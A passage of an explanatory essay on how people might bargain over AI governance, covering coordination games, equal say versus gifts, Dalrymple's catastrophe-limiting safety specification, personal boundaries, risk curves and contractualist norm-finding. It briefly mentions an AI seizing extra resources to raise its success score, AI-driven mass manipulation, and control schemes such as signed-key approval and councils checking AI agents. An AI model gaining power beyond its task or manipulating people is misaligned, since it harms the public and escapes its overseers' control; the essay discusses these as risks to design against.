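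Players in a stag hunt can still fail to cooperate. In the last row, a player who takes the safe route while the other races gets nothing, so it should cooperate only if it thinks the other is more than 60 per cent likely to do the same. If the safe route were worth 70 to each, that threshold would fall to about 27 per cent. The best part of Dalrymple's argument is that an attractive and visible outcome reduces how much rivals have to trust each other.

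That trust is harder to establish among more players. If one defector can spoil the agreement, and each of five rivals is independently 90 per cent likely to keep to it, the chance that all five do is 59 per cent. The reviewers' worry about international coordination is consistent with this calculation.

### Benefits are cheaper than seats

The players in Dalrymple's game are strategic actors such as states, not individuals. The numbers in its table would be the same even if a government kept its whole share for a ruling family, so the game doesn't support giving each person a separate seat.

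Equal seats could even make the safe route less attractive to the parties whose agreement matters most. Americans are about 4 per cent of humanity and Chinese people about 17 per cent. The US and Chinese governments might otherwise have divided control between themselves, but under equal seats, people in other countries would hold 79 per cent of the seats. American and Chinese citizens could also use their seats to oppose their own government's position, which many governments would count as a further loss.

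How much a government would lose by accepting an equal say for everyone depends on what it values. Suppose safe AI made world output a hundred times larger and an equal say led to equal shares of that output. Americans now produce about a quarter of world output, so an equal share would give them about seventeen times what they have today. In this example, a race would give them an even chance of taking everything or staying where they are, leaving aside the risk of catastrophe.

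A government that valued each extra dollar equally would choose the race unless it thought catastrophe was more than about 92 per cent likely, even if it considered a catastrophe no worse than losing. A government that valued each doubling of output equally would prefer equal shares once the risk passed about 6 per cent. Equal shares could therefore make sense even for a selfish government, if it cares more about becoming very rich than about becoming richer than everyone else. But governments in military competition often care about their relative wealth.

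However, both kinds of government would much prefer an even split with their one serious rival. Each would get half of everything, which is better than racing at almost any level of risk. If the two can agree without anyone else, self-interest leads them to the small deal that the sceptic predicted.

They could also give away 2 per cent of the new total, which would leave the other 6.5 billion people with more than three times what they have now. Dalrymple's answer is therefore a good argument that a coalition could afford to benefit everyone. But the recipients would have no say over the size of the gift, and the givers could later withdraw it.

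One compromise between seats and gifts is to use the status quo as the bargain's baseline. This can give every person a seat while preserving much of what the powerful already have, as it did for Ana when her district started with priority. Leading states might accept equal seats sooner on those terms than with a random dictator baseline. Ben could then refuse a loss, but he would still end up with less because of Ana's advantage.

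The talks now under way are between governments. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States had announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents. Voice of America reported in November that, according to the US Treasury Secretary, Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this. Talks about military safeguards are much narrower than a bargain over the whole future, so they can't settle the argument, but they do show that governments are negotiating first.

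### Unlikely, wrong or useless?

Calling equal seats naive can mean that they are unlikely, that they are wrong, or that they are useless even as a standard for judging the deals governments do make.

The arguments strongly support the view that governments and companies would probably reject an equal say for everyone. The most powerful parties can avoid a race in ways that require them to give up less, they can reach a deal without the rest of the world, and international bodies have rarely given people equal weight. Neither side in the forum exchange gave a probability. Equal seats would become more likely if leaders thought a race very dangerous, and if they had to agree before knowing who was ahead.

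Someone can predict that leaders will refuse equal seats and still think they ought to accept them. Nothing in the sceptic's case shows that equal seats would be wrong. The sceptic called the overrepresentation of powerful people "unattractive", and *Maximum Entropy Morality* objects to rule by an elite for reasons that favour spreading power more widely.

Insisting on an equal say could still do harm. In the stag hunt above, mutual safety is worth 40 to each player and a mutual race is worth 15. A negotiator who wrecked an unequal but workable agreement by demanding equal seats would leave both sides, and probably their citizens, much worse off. This is a good reason not to make equal seats a condition of signing. Habryka accepts this, saying he would settle for any reasonable division.

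The third conclusion doesn't follow from the first. The sceptic dismissed equal weighting as a practical solution, but it might still serve as a measure. Analysts could calculate what an equal bargain would have given each group and compare it with what the negotiators agreed.

In the three-district example, moving from the random dictator baseline to one that respected Ana's existing priority left Ben worse off by 0.16 and Cleo by 0.14. Those differences measure what Ana's head start was worth. Ben and Cleo also got less than the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would have given them, so the finding holds under either theory of fairness.

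Such a comparison doesn't need any government's consent. A random sample can supply the averages for large groups, but not rare losses like those of Ben's mother. The comparison can't force anyone to reopen a deal, but if the policy expires after a fixed period, Ben and Cleo would know how much to ask for in the next talks.

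## Would a narrower safety specification need less bargaining?

Leaders who would refuse to give everyone an equal say over the whole future might agree to it for a short list of disasters. Almost nobody wants a pandemic, whatever else they want, so an AI that only had to prevent catastrophes could work with very little information about people's preferences.

Dalrymple designed his plan around this idea. In *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, he proposed to specify only the absence of a catastrophe and perhaps "a handful of bounded constructive tasks", such as supplying clean water. That would give humanity time to work on the harder problem of deciding what a powerful AI should do for people in general.

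### Limits instead of wishes

In his 2022 post, davidad called the assumption behind this the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis ("deontic" means relating to duties and prohibitions). The hypothesis is that people can write an understandable list of features of the future, and that humanity will very probably survive if all of them stay near zero. Kolly and Segerie illustrate it with davidad's example of hearing. Someone who knows nothing about music can still protect people's ears by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. Ana may like opera and Ben techno, but they can agree on the limit without discussing either.

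Bargaining only over limits would take far less information than a full bargain, which requires 8.2 trillion utilities. To settle ten limits, ten answers from each person would be enough, or 82 billion in all. People can also answer a question about a limit directly, without having to choose between gambles, as they do when their utilities are measured.

The constructive tasks need restrictions of their own, because an AI can nearly always make success slightly more likely by gaining more power. Dalrymple would cap the score, for example at a 98 per cent chance of success. An AI that was already 98 per cent likely to supply a city with clean water couldn't raise its score by taking over the neighbouring reservoirs. The score would also cover everything the AI did along the way, so that a good result couldn't make up for harmful methods. And it would fall the further events departed from how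 they would have gone without powerful AI.

A 98 per cent cap suits water better than survival, because for survival it would leave a one-in-fifty chance of catastrophe. So the parties would have to choose a separate figure for each item on the list.

An expiry date on a policy reduces the risk the parties have to accept at any one time. If they allowed a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe a year, a week-long policy would carry a risk of about one in 52,000, and a thirty-year policy a risk of about 3 per cent. Dalrymple was optimistic about finding limits that would keep people safe for a few weeks while they looked for something better. Kolly and Segerie warned that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky. Renewing a weekly policy for thirty years would carry the same total risk of 3 per cent, but the parties could correct or stop it at each renewal.

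*Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, an online reply to the plan, expresses doubt that any finite set of rules would be enough. Dalrymple would look for forgotten rules by showing people simulated results, much as the elicitors look for loopholes. That should work for omissions people recognise when they see them.

### A boundary around each person

Dalrymple hoped to express many of the limits at once by having the AI respect a boundary around each person. He based the boundary on a concept from statistics called a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside, so that anything passing between the two must go through it. For a person, it would include the skin and the senses.

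A rule against crossing the body's boundary covers violence and pandemics, because a knife or a virus enters from outside. Cancer develops inside the boundary, and the AI would have to cross it to treat the disease. According to Kolly and Segerie, Dalrymple therefore expected that his architecture could stop people dying of violence or pandemics, but probably not of cancer. Leaving cancer out keeps the specification simple, but cancer kills about ten million people a year, and many patients would want the parties to reconsider the omission.

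A major advantage of the rule is that it doesn't depend on what the person inside the boundary prefers. Small children and people no interviewer ever reached would get the same protection as everyone else.

It would not protect Ben's mother from a power cut, though, because cutting off the electricity her ventilator needs doesn't cross her boundary. Lakin and davidad (2024), in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, agree that boundaries can't cover everything and that a specification would also need to include clean air, clean water and a small number of other requirements. Electricity for ventilators could go on that list, but then the parties would again be negotiating over who needs what.

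Dalrymple told Lakin that he wanted boundaries to express rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. The first two can conflict. An AI that enforced the first too strictly might stop a surgeon from cutting into a patient to remove a tumour, even though the patient had agreed to the operation. Critch, who worked out the cake example with Russell, had a broader idea, "boundary protocols", that could allow for consent. Dalrymple thought it would be better than his own version if it worked, but he didn't see how to fill in the mathematics.

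People also disagree about where some boundaries lie. A reader of the dialogue asked when a fetus gets its own boundary, whether euthanasia always violates one, and how much alcohol a person can serve someone before violating theirs. The reader suggested that an AI could follow the boundaries the law protects. That would make a specification easier to introduce in one country. But laws on abortion and euthanasia differ between countries, so a worldwide specification would have to adopt one position or vary by country.

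### How much risk is acceptable?

Parties who agree on what counts as a catastrophe may still accept different levels of risk. Societal risk curves, which plot how often accidents kill at least a given number of people, show these differences. A regulator can draw a limit on the same chart and reject any design whose curve rises above it.

Suppose Ben's group counts every death equally, while Ana's group especially fears disasters that destroy whole communities. The table gives illustrative figures for how often each group would accept an accident and how often accidents would happen under two ways of controlling the grid.

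| Accident kills at least | Ben's group accepts one every | Ana's group accepts one every | Central control has one every | Local control has one every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 10 years | 1 year | 20 years | 2 years |
| 10 people | 100 years | 100 years | 200 years | 200 years |
| 100 people | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 2,000 years | 20,000 years |
| 1,000 people | 10,000 years | 1,000,000 years | 20,000 years | 2,000,000 years |

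Central control satisfies Ben's group in every row but has too many large accidents for Ana's group. Local control satisfies Ana's group but has too many small accidents for Ben's. Neither design would meet a specification that included both limits, even though the two groups agree on every prediction.

If the pattern holds between the table's rows and no accident kills more than 1,000 people, accidents would kill an average of about 37 people a century under central control and about 82 under local control. Ana's group would accept more than twice as many deaths in exchange for fewer large disasters. A design with more backup batteries might satisfy everyone, but the groups would then have to agree on who pays for them.

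Societies do settle disputes over how much risk to accept. The think tank CFG found that government agencies commonly define acceptable levels of risk in other safety-critical industries, such as nuclear energy and aviation. This is good evidence that people can live with limits they would have set differently, but in these cases an agency decides for them. In his 2024 call, Dalrymple wanted to adapt risk curves to high-stakes AI, but no agency has worldwide authority over AI.

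A risk curve also leaves out who dies. The same curve could describe both a grid where accidents happen at random and one where they always happen in Ben's district.

### Which tasks, and who gains?

All three of the policies that Ana and Ben first considered could satisfy a specification that excludes only catastrophes, so the choice between them would have to depend on something else. It could depend on Dalrymple's penalty for departing from the status quo. The penalty would then favour Ana if her district already had priority, as a status quo baseline would.

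The tasks also create winners, because clean water has to reach some cities before others. Ending the period of acute risk may also require a very large project. A footnote to davidad's 2022 post mentions an initial period in which the AI builds "planetary-scale infrastructure". Governments would argue about where to put it, who owns it and who can switch it off.

People with different values can disagree even about what counts as a catastrophe. In the comments on Dalrymple's 2023 list, a reader imagined self-replicating machines that take the whole world apart, record how it was and use the records in a complicated calculation. Whether that would be a catastrophe depends on the moral value of the calculation. An AI that forbids everything of this kind may deprive humanity of a valuable future, but one that permits it may allow real catastrophes.

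The reader suggested postponing the question by having the AI block, for a limited time, every powerful AI system except those that human experts had approved and signed with a cryptographic key. Dalrymple confirmed that he had this in mind. But whoever controlled the key would decide which powerful AI systems were allowed, so the parties would have to bargain over control of the key instead.

### Mass manipulation

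Another comment under *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* warns that AI-generated propaganda might make everyone "effectively insane". Excluding this catastrophe seems to require a full account of human values. A specification would have to distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion, and the commenter doubted that anyone could do so without first settling which values, or which standards of reasoning, are correct.

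Dalrymple proposes to discourage manipulation without having to define it. The superintelligence itself may offer people only proofs, so the danger lies in the policy it produces. Once that policy was running, the penalty for departing from the status quo would discourage propaganda, as would a world model that deliberately leaves human behaviour very uncertain. If the AI can't predict how people will react to a message, the surest way to keep their lives on their usual course is to leave them alone.

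Somebody could remove this protection by giving the AI a detailed model of how human brains respond to language. Dalrymple classed that as misuse, which he hoped to prevent by limiting computing power worldwide and monitoring to enforce the limits.

The commenter then asked how to measure a departure from the status quo when every action has countless small effects on the future. They also asked how an AI penalized for such departures could still achieve its goals. Nobody in the exchange gave a definition. Another reader thought some interference with people's values was inevitable but that a short time limit would reduce it.

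The missing definition would involve a political choice as well as a mathematical one. An AI that prevents pandemics might need to persuade people to accept a vaccine. People may die if the penalty stops it from doing so, but if public health is an exception, the parties have to agree on which messages qualify. Dalrymple's answer is a sensible defence against accidental propaganda, but it doesn't remove that disagreement. It also seems to rule out the very persuasive chatbot that Kolly and Segerie gave as an example of a pivotal process.

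### Seating only the people affected

A bargain also gets smaller if only the people affected by an application take part. A bargain among the ten million customers of a power grid needs 820 times fewer utility functions than one among everyone in the world. Those customers may also give better answers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that the people most exposed to a harm tend to know more about its effects.

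The difficulty is that an AI's effects spread from one domain to another. In his thesis, Dalrymple gives the example of a lockdown, which changes the demand for electricity. People on the grid therefore have an interest in how an AI manages epidemics, even if they live far from the outbreak. Whoever decides who is affected can leave out people likely to object.

Separate bargains also prevent useful trades. Suppose Ana values getting her way on electricity at 8 and on water at 2, while Ben's values are the reverse. If they split each dispute evenly, both get 5. If they negotiate over both together, Ana can have her way on electricity and Ben on water, and both get 8.

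For a grid or a hospital, these costs may be worth paying. For catastrophes there is nothing to save, because everyone is affected.

### Norms that people could accept

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes a larger change, in which people would negotiate standards for each kind of AI system instead of combining their preferences. For the grid, Ana and Ben might agree that no district may lose power a second time until every other district has lost it once, and that every home ventilator must have a backup battery. The controller could follow both rules without knowing anyone's utilities.

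The paper argues that people with different values will find it easier to agree on principles than on a ranking of every possible outcome. Principles are also easier for the public to debate. Where an AI system hardly affects outsiders, failing to agree does little harm, because each group can run its own system. But Ana and Ben can't each apply their own rule to the same shortage. The paper concedes that disagreement is more dangerous where one party's AI system harms others, and could lead to conflict or exploitation. It expresses the hope that people would at least negotiate minimum safety standards.

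The paper cites the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who held that principles should be ones nobody could reasonably reject. Under this test, the strength of a person's reason matters more than the number of people who share it. Ben's mother could reasonably reject a rule that left her unable to breathe, even if she were the only person it endangered. Gregg, who refuses any AI that spares heretics, would have to show that his reason was good. The test could therefore protect one vulnerable person without letting one fanatic block everything, which neither the Pareto test nor the group veto can do.

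But it needs a judge, and Gregg would reject any judge who ruled against him. If a court heard such cases, Ben's mother would have a right to a hearing instead of a veto, and her safety would depend on persuading the court.

### Agreements without a negotiation

Where people haven't agreed on a norm, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests using one that they would hypothetically agree to. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, describe how an AI system could find such a norm using few resources. Their ideal is the agreement that everyone affected would reach with unlimited time and information, and they use Nash's product of gains as one way to define it. The AI system approximates that agreement with whichever method is worth the resources it uses.

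Bringing the people together to negotiate takes the most resources. In virtual bargaining, which takes fewer, the AI system models each person's interests and simulates the negotiation. It can simplify further by predicting what would happen if everybody followed a proposed rule. Applying a rule that an earlier negotiation or simulation produced takes the fewest resources.

Rules sometimes give the wrong answer, and an AI system should then switch to a more careful method. Levine and colleagues give the example of a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. One New Year's Eve, a host invites all the affected neighbours to a party, and they consent to the noise. The rule stands in for an agreement among neighbours, so a system that understood the rule's purpose would make an exception.

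The researchers tested four language models on 240 situations that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a research partner's protected file when it can't reach the partner to ask. In half the cases, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone involved. When prompted to follow rules, the models wrote short answers but often got these harder cases wrong. When prompted to simulate a negotiation, they were almost always right but wrote the most. When prompted to choose between the two methods, their results fell in between.

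"Right" here means a model gave the answer the researchers had chosen. The people in the cases were fictional, so none of them could object that the model had misjudged them. The experiment is fair evidence that models can apply a given idea of agreement with more or less effort, but it doesn't show that real people would accept the results.

The formula Levine and colleagues suggest for choosing a method also has a flaw. It subtracts the method's cost from the product of people's gains, so the result depends on the units used for utility. Suppose a simple rule that costs nothing gives Ana and Ben the night cuts, with a product of 4, while a simulated negotiation finds rotation, with a product of 9. If the simulation costs 10, it isn't worth running. But multiplying Ben's utilities by ten makes the products 40 and 90, and the simulation is then worth running. The units don't affect which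 policy Nash's formula picks, but they can change which method this formula picks, so somebody has to choose them.

If billions of people each have a gain below 1, the product of their gains would be so close to zero that almost any cost would outweigh it. The AI system would then always use the rule with the lowest cost. The researchers present the formula as only one possible version, and a better one could probably avoid this problem.

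Deciding who checks the simulation is a harder problem. If the grid operator's AI system concludes that Ben would have agreed to lose power first, Ben learns this only when his electricity is cut. Levine and colleagues suggest that AI systems could argue for different stakeholders while a human committee accepts or rejects the outcome. That would catch some mistakes, but the committee, rather than Ben, would decide whether to refuse.

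Using models from several developers would at least prevent one company from deciding what everybody would accept. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple would ideally keep AI agents in check in a similar way, with a council of 5 to 31 centres of power that have different cultures and model weights. But models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes about the same people.

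A right to demand a real negotiation would give people more protection. Levine and colleagues already consider real bargaining especially important in new situations that involve many parties. The controller could follow its rules on ordinary evenings and negotiate with the people affected when Ben complains. But Levine and colleagues' framework currently has the AI system decide when a case deserves that much effort, so Ben would need the right to decide that himself.
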